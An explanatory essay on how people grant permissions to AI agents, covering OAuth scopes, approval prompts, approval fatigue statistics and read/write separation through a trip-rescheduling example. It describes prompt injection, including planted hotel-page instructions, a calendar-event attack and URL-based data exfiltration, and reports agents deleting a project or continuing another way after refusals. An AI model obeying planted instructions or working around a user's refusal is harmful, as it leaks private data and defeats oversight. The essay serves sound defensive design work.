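# Designing how people grant permissions to AI agents

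## Agents, access grants and approval prompts

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools it can act with, such as mail, files, a browser or a payment service. A chatbot without tools can write a cancellation letter to a hotel, but an agent with access to a mailbox can also send it. A person gives an agent a task and the access it needs through a sequence of screens called a *permission flow*. The flow produces one or more *grants*, which are recorded permissions that fix what the agent may do, to what, and for how long. Phones and web services have had permission screens for well over a decade. With an agent, the person agrees to the access before anyone knows exactly how the agent will use it, because the model chooses its steps as it goes along.

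*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the body that maintains the internet's technical standards, defines a *tool* as a specific function that an agent can call, such as one that searches flights or sends an email. The model only produces text. The software around it supplies a list of available tools, and the model writes a call that names a tool and gives the details, such as an email's recipient, subject and body. The software runs the call and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next call, until the task is done or something stops it. Before a call runs, ordinary software can allow it, refuse it, or hold it until a person has answered. The service that receives the call can also refuse it.

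### A trip to move

Take an invented case. Someone has a three-day work trip next week, has to move it by a week, and gives the job to an agent. The agent needs eight steps:

1. read the calendar;
2. search mail for the existing bookings;
3. compare hotels on the web;
4. draft a message to two colleagues;
5. move the calendar entries;
6. cancel the old hotel, which costs nothing tonight and €80 after that;
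7. book a new hotel for €420;
8. send the message.

This is the kind of dull errand people would like to hand off, and it already involves a mailbox, a calendar, the open web, two hotel sites and a payment card.

### How access reaches the agent

An agent usually gets access to the mailbox and the calendar through a connected account, using a standard called OAuth. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that without OAuth, people gave their password to the company behind an app. That company had to store the password and could do anything the owner could. The owner could shut out one app only by changing the password, which shut out every other app too. Under OAuth, the app sends the person to the account provider's own page, where they sign in and see a consent screen listing what the app wants. If the person agrees, the provider issues an access token, a string that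 represents a specific scope and duration of access. The app attaches the token to each later request, and the provider's servers check it. Access can continue after the token expires, because the provider may also issue a refresh token, which the app uses to get new access tokens without bringing the person back.

A *scope* is the set of data and actions that a grant covers. In OAuth, each scope is a fixed label with a one-line description, and developers choose from the provider's list. Google's list for Gmail ranges from seeing and editing email labels to "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email". Developers can limit what they request. For example, xAI first requests a scope for reading Gmail when a user connects it to the assistant Grok, and requests the scopes for changing and sending mail only when an organisation's administrators enable those tools. But even carefully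 chosen scopes are coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a type of operation, such as initiating a transfer, whereas the user's task implies one particular transfer. Similarly, the same scope for sending mail covers a note to two colleagues and a note to the whole address book.

The operating system controls access to files on a laptop. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user asks an agent to clean up a downloads folder, so the agent needs to read and delete files only in that folder. Operating systems have prompts and sandboxes (enclosures that limit what a program can reach), but no standard connects a task given in words to a permission for a single folder. Developers also often install the agent's local component with the user's full rights.

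For step 6, the agent may open the hotel's site in a browser where the traveller is already logged in. No consent screen appears, and the agent's clicks look like the traveller's. Chen and colleagues describe how this can go wrong even with a well-behaved agent: a research assistant downloads hundreds of papers through its user's subscription, and the database's operators suspect an attack or scraping and lock the user's account. The site sets no limits specific to the agent, so any such limits come from the agent's maker, and makers differ a great deal. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes permissions for individual sites and a ban on purchases in every mode, so with that product the traveller would have to do step 7 in person. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial products.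 They found no permission settings for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent went into Gmail freely. They tested in May and June 2026, and such products change quickly.

The last route is the *approval prompt*, where the user decides whether to allow a particular action while the agent is working. In Android Studio, a program for writing phone apps, the coding agent's prompts offer "Allow" for a single occasion and "Always allow" for repeated work, according to Google's *Manage agent permissions*. "Always allow" creates a *standing rule*, which applies to every later action of the same kind. The rule can cover more than people may expect, because permission for something general, such as writing files, automatically authorises all the related smaller tools.

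Most products combine these routes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examines 21 production agent systems. People configure scopes in 16 of them and give approval during work in 15, so at least ten have both.

### Access to an account, approval of an action

Access grants and approval prompts are easy to confuse because both appear as a box with a button for saying yes. When a user connects Gmail to Anthropic's assistant Claude, Google's consent screen mentions permission to send email, and the user accepts once. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude still asks by default before each message that it sends, replies to or forwards. In the trip example, the access grant applies to the mailbox in general, while the approval prompt at step 8 applies only to one text and two recipients.

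Chen and colleagues make the same distinction more formally. Authority at the "grant layer" determines what an agent may do in principle, such as book picnic spots, while evidence at the "execution layer" records that the user approved this picnic spot, at $25, on this date. They argue that OAuth handles the authority but has no standard way to produce the evidence.

The two permissions are also enforced by different companies: Google's servers check the token, and Anthropic's software shows the prompt. If the user switches Claude to its Auto mode, messages can go out without a prompt unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Switching modes doesn't change the consent given to Google. Declining a message doesn't change it either, and a user who wants to end the connection has to delete it in Claude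 or in the Google account. So a traveller who feels safe because "it always asks me first" is relying on a setting in the agent's software, since the grant from Google would allow every message.

Timing is also a problem. OAuth is designed for a person to approve a fixed list of scopes at the start, when the reason for them is fresh in mind, but an agent's needs often become clear only partway through a task. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asks on Monday for help with a picnic and on Tuesday afternoon receives an unexplained request for permission to book parks and change the calendar. The request looks odd, and possibly like phishing. The obvious way for a developer to avoid such interruptions is to request, on Monday, every permission the agent might need.

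### Four moments of oversight

Consent screens and prompts are only some of the ways people oversee agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies four forms of oversight, based on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced software developers about what they do before, during and after an agent's work.

*A priori control* means setting limits before a task begins. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default mode. In *co-planning*, the person and the agent work out the approach together, often by splitting a large task into small ones. *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent and stepping in, which the developers rarely did. Some noticed trouble only because a run took unusually long, and one found that correcting the agent midway did not work and had to stop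 it, rewrite the request and start again. *Post hoc review* means checking the result afterwards. The developers talked about this form most, but many judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it.

For the trip, the user would connect the calendar but not the bank, review the eight steps before the agent starts, watch it work, and read the confirmations at the end.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers do. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that their own questions shaped the division by time, and they suspect that monitoring was rare because the tasks were small. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and found the same broad pattern of people setting limits in advance, following the work as it happens and reviewing it afterwards.

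All of these people build software, however, which probably makes reviewing an agent's work afterwards look more effective than it is for other tasks. A developer can read an agent's changes before they go into the product, but a traveller who reviews the trip afterwards finds the old hotel booking gone, €420 spent and the message in two inboxes. Errands like this one need more protection earlier. If people seldom watch the agent work, an approval prompt at least lets them check it at a chosen point, though their attention declines as the prompts pile up (*approval fatigue*).

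### What one broad request would permit

The guiding principle for setting limits beforehand is *least privilege*, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. Michael and Roesner trace it to a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, and Google similarly tells developers to choose the narrowest scope possible. The principle limits the damage an agent's mistakes can do, but doesn't make them less frequent.

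Agents need it more than most programs because of *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text in a page, message or file and mistakes it for instructions. The model receives both the user's request and the fetched page as text, and Michael and Roesner hold that agents unavoidably mix up instructions and data. At step 3, a hotel's page could contain an instruction to forward the user's recent mail to some address. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from following instructions found in emails or web content in any permission mode, but this rule helps only as far as the model can distinguish those instructions from the user's.

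Now suppose that the agent opens with a single request, for "full access to mail, calendar and browser".

| Part of the request | What the trip needs | What the request also permits |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | Find the bookings; draft and send one message to two colleagues | Read all other mail, write to anyone, delete everything permanently |
| Calendar | Read the dates; move the trip's entries | Delete whole calendars and change who can see them |
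| Browser | Compare hotels, cancel one, book another | Act on any site where the traveller is logged in, including a bank or an employer's systems |

The mail row is based on Gmail's widest scope, which Google tells developers to request only if their app must delete messages without first moving them to the trash. None of the eight steps deletes a message. Google's widest calendar scope covers "all the calendars you can access", which may include colleagues' calendars, although a narrower scope covers only events on calendars the user owns.

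Access to the mailbox exposes more than the table shows. Google reminds users that mail may hold private correspondence and sensitive documents. Many websites also send password-reset links by email, so whoever controls the mailbox can often get into other accounts. The access can continue after the trip until the traveller remembers to withdraw it, and by then the app may have copied data to its own servers, where Google cannot protect it.

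A careful developer could remove most of this access by requesting permission only to read mail, send mail and change events on the traveller's own calendars, and by limiting the browser to the hotel sites. The agent could then no longer reach the bank or permanently delete mail. The planted line at step 3 would still be dangerous. Gmail's scope for reading messages covers the whole mailbox, because Google offers no scope for hotel bookings alone. The scope for composing covers both drafting and sending, so even saving a draft in Gmail at step 4 requires a permission that also allows sending. An agent with the narrowest scopes that fit the eight steps could therefore still forward the traveller's mail to a stranger, unless something other than the OAuth grant restricts the recipients or holds the message until the traveller has seen it.

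## Why people accept broad access requests

If the request for full access to mail, calendar and browser appears at ten in the evening, two hours before the old hotel starts charging €80, the traveller will very likely accept it. Both careful and careless people do this, for several largely unrelated reasons.

Most of the recent evidence comes from programmers. Their agents work largely through *shell commands*, which are text instructions to the computer, such as to start a program or delete a folder. Programmers often have to approve a command before the agent's software runs it. They should understand these approval requests better than most travellers understand a consent screen, but they also see far more requests.

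### Phones and browsers

People overlooked access requests before AI agents existed. In 2012, researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to permissions while installing an app, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of the online respondents could answer all three questions testing their understanding of permissions. Most of these people never really decided whether to grant access, because they wanted an app and the permissions screen was just a step in installing it.

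In 2013, Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* reported how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. People heeded most warnings about malware and phishing, continuing past about a tenth of them in Firefox and a quarter in Chrome. When the browsers warned that they could not verify a site's identity, Firefox users clicked past a third of the warnings and Chrome users past 70.2%. Bitdefender quotes the Chrome figure and the researchers' conclusion that a warning's design can change behaviour a great deal. The two browsers had different users, so design may not account for the whole gap. The researchers also advised designers to limit the number of warnings people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

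People can pay attention to security messages such as malware warnings, but those warnings are rare for most people and block pages they can usually do without. An agent's requests come often, and each one holds up a job the user has asked for.

### Habit

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Amazon's coding agent Kiro approved 97.1% over one week, according to Giri and Raina's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (2026). Kiro prompted users before 15.8% of its tool calls that week, so they withheld approval for four or five of every thousand calls.

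These approval rates prove little by themselves. If one prompt in a thousand asks for something dangerous, someone who judges every prompt perfectly will approve 99.9% of them, which is hard to distinguish from the 100% approved by someone who never reads any. Most prompts seem to be routine. One Amazon employee had to answer 15 of them while Kiro set up a workspace, for things as basic as listing the files in a folder. Anthropic accepts that most of its prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it still interprets the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, partly because users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them. That comparison is only suggestive, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

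A better test is to plant a request that nobody should approve. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) caught it. An *automatic reviewer*, a second model that decides whether an agent's action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The reviewer stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped six that the reviewer had let through. By subtraction, 110 got past both.

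The testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automatic reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but some of it may have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked through fastest, unless the dangerous commands appeared at random times. Fatigue within the session cannot explain why testers approved about five in six dangerous commands early on. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the commands, or not cared.

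The testers had little reason to care, because the code was not theirs and they would have lost nothing if a folder were deleted. A developer with a week of unsaved work in that folder might look harder, so 13.6% is probably too low an estimate for real projects. The gap between people and the automatic reviewer is then probably too wide as well, because the model doesn't need a personal stake to block a command. However, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic also published these figures to justify making the automatic reviewer its default. The decline during a session seems more reliable, since the testers had equally little to lose at the beginning and at the end.

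*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) also found evidence of drift, among people who review code changes proposed by AI agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of Copilot's changes and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. An analysis of the effort reviewers put into their comments favoured habituation over the explanation that they had only learned, correctly, to trust a good agent. However, among reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five points, 35% became stricter. The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues studied said they had drifted towards approval too, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

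### Commands in place of consequences

Even an attentive person may lack the information to answer a permission prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to prompts that show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. The paper analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that misused their access to files or had a flaw that would let them do so. An uninformative prompt was one of the causes in 31 of the reports.

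In one example, a user asks OpenAI's agent Codex to replace a single word in a file. Codex asks permission to run a dense line of code that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, edits the text and then searches the result. Only someone fluent in shell code can confirm that the command changes just that word. Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in setup.py, which the prompt doesn't show.

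The count of 31 reports out of 290 is probably too low, because the reports come from software forums, social media and similar places, and a person who approved an innocent-looking command may never connect it with the damage. Still, unclear wording was far from the only problem, and better wording would not have affected most of the reported cases.

Some evidence suggests that people review an agent's actions more closely when they can see concrete effects. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Those who habitually inspected *diffs*, which are line-by-line views of what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without scrutiny, including running destructive commands and reading secrets such as passwords. This is a correlation, and careful people may simply be more likely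 to inspect diffs.

At step 6 of the trip, a prompt could show the URL of the hotel's cancellation page and a booking number, or it could show the hotel's name, the nights the traveller is giving up, and that cancelling is free until midnight. Both versions describe the same action, but only the second lets the traveller notice that the agent has picked the wrong booking.

### The price of saying no

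When a user refuses a request, the agent immediately stops or asks another question, and the work remains undone. Giri and Raina quote a Kiro user who complained that approving every action during a long task "kills momentum". In a survey by Wu and colleagues, half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who felt more pressure to keep up with others agreed more strongly.

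The harm from accepting a broad request is uncertain and may come much later, if at all. In the reports Zhong and colleagues collected, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later, and 8% had not noticed at all, counting only cases where this was known. Security researchers reported the unnoticed cases, which typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys. The true share of unnoticed harm must be higher, since people cannot report what they never discover. Noticing quickly does not always help, either. Of the cases where it was clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved a permanent loss, such as the loss of personal data that had no backup.

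If the traveller declines the request, they must do eight steps by hand before midnight or pay €80. Accepting has no downside that evening. If an instruction planted in a hotel's web page later makes the agent forward some private mail, the traveller may never find out, and so never learn from it. People who have accepted twenty such requests without visible trouble have what looks to them like good evidence that accepting is safe.

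Refusing a request can also fail to achieve what the person wanted. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about turning down several requests, after which the agent continued another way. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, which is useful when a task doesn't need the sensitive data. But if the person objected to the purpose and the software applied the refusal to only one command, refusing starts to seem like wasted effort.

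### All or nothing

Sometimes a broad request is the only one available. An app on a Mac can ask for *Full Disk Access*, which lifts most of the system's protections around private data. It exists so that backup programs can copy everything. In October 2026, Apple warned that some developers' use of it could expose people's documents, mail, messages and web history, and that users might not understand the risk (Pogorelec, *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, 2026). Apple expected more autonomous agents to increase the risk and announced additional controls without giving details.

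Another Mac switch bundled even more permissions. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) reports that this one switch in macOS 27.2 let an app view and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. Someone who wanted an agent to handle only their mail could not use the switch to grant only that. If they accepted, we can conclude that they wanted the agent's help more than they feared the whole bundle, but not whether they would have agreed to keyboard monitoring on its own.

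Apple began to split up bundled permissions in a test version of macOS 27.3 in November. Users can now give an automation tool access to Mail but not Messages. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) reports that when users add an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is "Choose Folders". To grant full access, they must click a red button for each type of data, then turn the access on and enter a password.

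This made the narrow choice possible but not easy. Apps could not specify which folders they needed, so users had to work that out from the developer's instructions, and Apple advised anyone unsure to contact the developer. Tsai, who makes Mac software, also wanted a read-only option, so that apps would not scare users by asking for more access than they need. By early December Apple had dealt with part of this. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) describes a feature called Private Folders that lets an app request particular sensitive folders. Apple's software will also show users how many emails they could be exposing, according to AppleInsider's *macOS Private Folders tells you how much you risk* (2026).

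In *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (2026), Viticci expects experienced users to click happily through the new warnings, while others get a way to limit an app they don't quite trust. That might lead more people to use agents. Viticci also has some sympathy for the complaint that the warnings suit Apple commercially, since its own Siri AI has comparable access without the same screens. Pogorelec notes in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) that the new controls apply only to new requests, so people who accepted the old bundle keep their existing permissions.

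### Turning the prompts off

People who are tired of permission prompts can usually stop them. The Codex prompt for the one-word change also offered a "don't ask again" option for the editing command. The user was thinking about one file, but choosing that option would let the agent use the command on other files without asking.

In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a permission prompt. It counted 5% who allowed any command, and another 43% whose rules were nearly as broad because they allowed a general-purpose program such as Python. An agent that can always use Python can write and run a script that deletes or uploads files. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

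Many users go beyond setting rules and turn off permission prompts. Claude Code has a mode that does this, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in it. 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. In Kiro, the equivalent setting was on at the start of 13.4% of sessions. Giri and Raina think many people turned it on after seeing too many prompts, even though each prompt made sense on its own.

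Because of these escapes, the 97% approval rate covers only the requests that somebody still had to answer. It leaves out sessions without prompts and commands that a standing rule had already allowed. One might expect the remaining prompts to be less routine, yet people approve nearly all of those too.

Automatic approval was a cause in 80 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, well over twice as many as unclear prompts. Some users in the reports also switched off protections that got in their way. One user of the coding tool Cursor had a sensible reason to disable its deletion safeguard, which was to let the agent clear out duplicate files, but the change left far more than the duplicates unprotected. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

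The products leave people few better options. In the commercial agents Michael and Roesner tried, the only alternative to answering prompts was often an automatic reviewer that users had little or no control over. They also cite research in which people worn out by privacy decisions became more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much access.

### Care in the wrong place

Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still often approve the agents' actions without looking closely. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how carefully they reviewed the code their agents wrote, and how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

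The careful reviewers paid much less attention to what the agent did than to the code it produced. Only 20% of the respondents kept or checked a record of their agents' actions. This is dangerous because an action can do harm that never appears in the code. For example, an agent may read a file of passwords while fixing a bug and still deliver a good fix.

Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could injure someone also reported more approval without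 close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot establish causation, but it makes ignorance an unlikely main explanation. I would not expect a permission flow that relies on a general warning about risk to help much.

A traveller might carefully compare the new hotel's price, location and breakfast, then spend two seconds on the access request. Among the seven types of action, developers were most relaxed about an agent using the internet, outside services and connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review. An agent that reschedules a trip does almost all of its work this way.

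### When accepting is reasonable

A more charitable reading of this evidence is that people accept requests because accepting is usually right. Wu and colleagues caution that approving a familiar or low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, and they treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. Close review also takes time and attention. Reading a thousand prompts at ten seconds each takes nearly three hours, and that effort prevents little harm if the only dangerous prompt would have deleted a scratch file.

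The same reasoning applies to the traveller's access request. Suppose full access has a one in a thousand chance of causing serious trouble on this errand, and the trouble would cost €5,000. The expected loss is then €5. Rescheduling the trip by hand might take an hour, and many people would happily pay €5 to avoid that, so accepting is the sensible choice on these invented numbers.

But the traveller doesn't know either number, and the request for full access doesn't include them. The risk also accumulates. A one in a thousand chance of loss on each errand comes to almost one in ten over a hundred separate errands, and a grant that outlasts the trip leaves some of the risk in place after the errand is done. Part of the loss may fall on people who had no say in the grant, such as the traveller's colleagues. Apple pointed out that when a communication app gets such access, it can compromise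 the privacy of everyone the user writes to.

The charitable reading also assumes that people approve harmless requests quickly and take more time over harmful ones. But most testers approved a planted command that was clearly dangerous, although they had nothing of their own to lose. In the survey, 21% of developers often let an agent read secrets or other sensitive files without close review. Some of them may have had good reasons, such as working on a test project whose passwords protect nothing, but it seems unlikely that they all did.

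The charitable reading is right that blaming the user misses the point. A person who faces a hundred similar permission boxes, most of them harmless and many hard to interpret, is sensible to answer most of them quickly, but will then answer the dangerous one quickly too. The traveller is also comparing only two choices, granting full access or doing an hour of work by hand. If the developer had offered a narrower request that saved the same hour with much less at risk, accepting the broad one would no longer be sensible.

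## Sorting an agent's actions into reading and writing

To offer the traveller a narrower request, a developer first has to divide up the agent's actions. The simplest division is between *read authority*, which is permission to look at data without changing it, and *write authority*, which is permission to change, send, buy, publish or delete something. On the trip, reading the calendar, searching the mail and comparing hotels are reads, and the other five steps are writes. An agent with only read authority could find the bookings and suggest a hotel, but it could not cancel the wrong booking.

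People who work with agents already treat reading and writing differently. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and put their questions about permissions to the 107 who had noticed an agent asking for it. Of these, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 69.2% were less likely to allow an agent to delete files. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the whole C drive, preferred to delete files by hand even when the deletion was justified.

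The same people answered differently when the survey specified the kind of data. 61.7% would never let an agent access sensitive data, and 58.9% would never let it access email or other personal information, but only 23.4% would never let it delete data. Respondents who liked read-only access were probably picturing project files, and many programmers can restore a deleted file from a backup or an earlier version. The traveller's agent needs to search a mailbox, which most of these practitioners say they would never allow.

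### Account scopes

For a connected account, the provider enforces the split between reading and writing. If the agent's token covers only reading, Google's servers reject a request to send email, regardless of what the model has written or what instructions it has picked up from a web page. The app's own software can't override this either, which makes it the firmest way to separate permission to read from permission to write.

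Google divides Gmail access as follows, leaving out a few scopes for add-ons, labels, settings and imported mail.

| Gmail scope | Reading | Sending | Changing and deleting | Google's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Labels and headers, no message text | No | No | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | All messages and settings | No | No | Restricted |
| gmail.send | No | Yes | No | Sensitive |
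| gmail.compose | Drafts | Yes | Drafts | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | All messages | Yes | Yes, but no permanent deletion that skips the trash | Restricted |
| Full access | All messages | Yes | Yes, including permanent deletion | Restricted |

For the trip, a developer could combine gmail.readonly for step 2 with gmail.send for step 8. The agent would keep the draft from step 4 in its own context window, so it would not need gmail.compose, and it could not alter or delete existing messages. If the developer also waits until step 8 to request gmail.send, the agent cannot yet send mail when it reads a planted instruction at step 3. The instruction may still be in the context window at step 8, so the delay reduces the risk but does not remove it. The metadata scope is narrower than gmail.readonly, but it would show the agent only that a hotel had written and the subject line, and the booking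 number is usually in the body of the message.

Google's permission ratings don't match the division between reading and writing. Google rates permission to read a whole mailbox as "restricted" and permission to send from it as "sensitive," the less strict rating. An app that stores or transmits restricted data on servers must go through a security assessment.

One scope for Google Drive, Google's file storage service, lets an app see, edit, create and delete only the files a person uses with that app. Google recommends this scope and rates it non-sensitive. Another scope lets an app see and download every file in the Drive but change none of them, yet Google's *Restricted Scopes* lists it with the scope for editing and deleting everything. In *Requesting Minimum Scopes*, Google tells developers whose features handle only specific files not to request the broad scopes. The traveller, too,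 usually has less to worry about from an agent that can delete one itinerary than from one that can read every tax return and contract in the account.

The calendar has a similar range of scopes. Google's *CalendarScopes* includes one for seeing only when a person is free, another for seeing events on calendars the person owns, and another for creating, changing and deleting those events. Step 1 needs the scope for seeing events, because the agent has to find the trip's entries. Step 5 needs the scope for changing events, which also lets the agent delete them.

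A developer can also lose the split between reading and writing by accident. In *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a thread on the forum of the automation tool n8n, a user set up a Google project with read-only scopes but could sign in only by granting full permission. Another user explained that n8n's ready-made Gmail connection automatically adds the scopes for changing and composing mail. The workaround was to set up a custom connection by hand. One forum thread can't show how common this is, but anyone who builds an agent from ready-made parts should read the consent screen those parts produce.

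### Labels on tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting a model to outside services. Each service, called a *server*, supplies a list of tools with names and descriptions. The software around the model, called the *client*, must identify which tools only read data so it can decide when to ask the user before using one.

A post by the Model Context Protocol's maintainers (2026) describes the labels that a server can attach to a tool. A read-only hint marks a tool that changes nothing, while a destructive hint marks one that may destroy something rather than only add to it. Other hints mark tools that can safely run twice and tools that deal with the outside world. A client might run a read-only tool without asking the user and show a warning before running a destructive one. For example, if an agent cleaning up old files calls a deletion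 tool, the client can first list the files to be deleted.

The defaults are cautious. If a tool has no labels, the client should assume that it writes, may make destructive changes and interacts with outside systems. Many servers don't label their tools, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The server's developer writes the labels and no central authority checks them, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it can't trust. The maintainers decided to call every label a hint and leave clients to judge the source. The documentation for one of the protocol's programming kits, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, says more bluntly that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on labels from an untrusted server.

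A client could reasonably accept a "destructive" label from any server but a "read-only" label only from servers it has reason to trust. If a server falsely labels a tool as destructive, the user sees one needless warning, but if it falsely labels a tool as read-only, the user sees no warning before the tool makes changes.

Most clients don't make such distinctions. According to the Model Context Protocol maintainers, they treat installing a server as proof that the user trusts it. A traveller who adds a hotel-search tool therefore also vouches for its labels, probably without knowing that it has any. When the maintainers wrote in March 2026, no client showed the labels in its approval prompts. The closest thing to a reading-only choice in a widely used product was a read-only mode from GitHub, a service for storing and sharing code, and about 17% of users had turned it on. That is far below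 the 98.1% who view read-only requests favourably, but the two figures are compatible because most people who like an agent that only reads also want it to finish the job.

### Files and websites

A single "read" or "write" label doesn't work for a tool that runs shell commands, because one command may list a folder and the next may empty it. For files, the operating system has to enforce the distinction. The developer runs the agent in a sandbox that lets it open files but not save, rename or delete them. The system blocks a deletion even if it is hidden in a script with a harmless name, so nobody has to work out beforehand what each command does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) names OpenAI's Codex as an agent that combines an operating-system sandbox with approval prompts and fixed rules.

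Such enclosures also make people more willing to grant access. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents were more likely to agree when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, and 81.3% when the access had clear bounds. But a sandbox that protects files from changes doesn't keep their contents secret. If the agent can read a file and reach the internet, it can send the contents out, so the developer has to restrict the network connection separately.

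Websites have neither scopes nor file permissions, so the browser has to separate reading from writing. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design, which keeps two lists of sites for each task. The agent may read content on sites in the read-only list, and may also click and type on those in the read-writable list. For the trip, a comparison site could go on the read-only list and the two hotels' sites on the read-writable list, while the traveller's bank would be on neither.

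The agent may propose a site, but a separate component decides whether the site is relevant to the task. That component never receives the content of web pages, so text planted on a page cannot influence it directly. Chrome also withholds from the model parts of a page that come from unlisted sites. For example, the model does not receive another company's advertisement on a hotel's page, although the traveller can still see it.

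Google's first version tracked only the read-writable list because, as Parker explains, it is hard to strike the right balance before seeing how the limits affect people's tasks. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, still describes the limit as keeping the agent to sites strictly relevant to the task. The separate list for reading is a good idea, but its practical value has not yet been shown.

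Anthropic's Claude in Chrome bases its permissions less on whether an action is a write than on what kind of write it is. A user can choose to always allow actions on a site, which covers both reading and clicking. Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information into a page or grants an authorisation, and permanent deletions need explicit permission in every mode.

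### What a read can give away

Reading doesn't change the data, but it can't be undone. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, makes this point in the Associated Press report *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). An agent with access to a credit card can read the whole transaction history within seconds. The owner can withdraw access later, but there is "no taking back" what the agent has already seen.

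Chrome's designers seem to agree that some reading needs consent. According to Parker, the agent must ask before opening certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information. The browser checks the address against a fixed list, so the safeguard doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

Reading also exposes an agent to prompt injection, so a read that is harmless by itself can steer a later write. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The Model Context Protocol maintainers cite a demonstration in which an attacker put instructions in the description of a calendar event. The agent read the event with a calendar tool and carried out the instructions with a tool for running code.

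They conclude that risk depends on the whole session, not on any one tool. A tool that searches mail is fairly safe in an agent that can do nothing else. In an agent that can also open web pages, it can supply the data for a theft. By step 3 of the trip, the model has both private mail from step 2 and untrusted hotel pages in its context, so an attacker would need only a way to send the mail out.

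An agent that isn't allowed to click or type anything can still leak private data by loading a web page. To load a page, a browser sends the page's address to the server, and an address can carry extra text. A planted instruction could tell the agent to open a page on the attacker's site with the booking number, or a sentence from a private message, added to the end of the address. The attacker then finds that text in the server's records, even though the agent has only "read" a page. Parker describes a countermeasure in which Chrome restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

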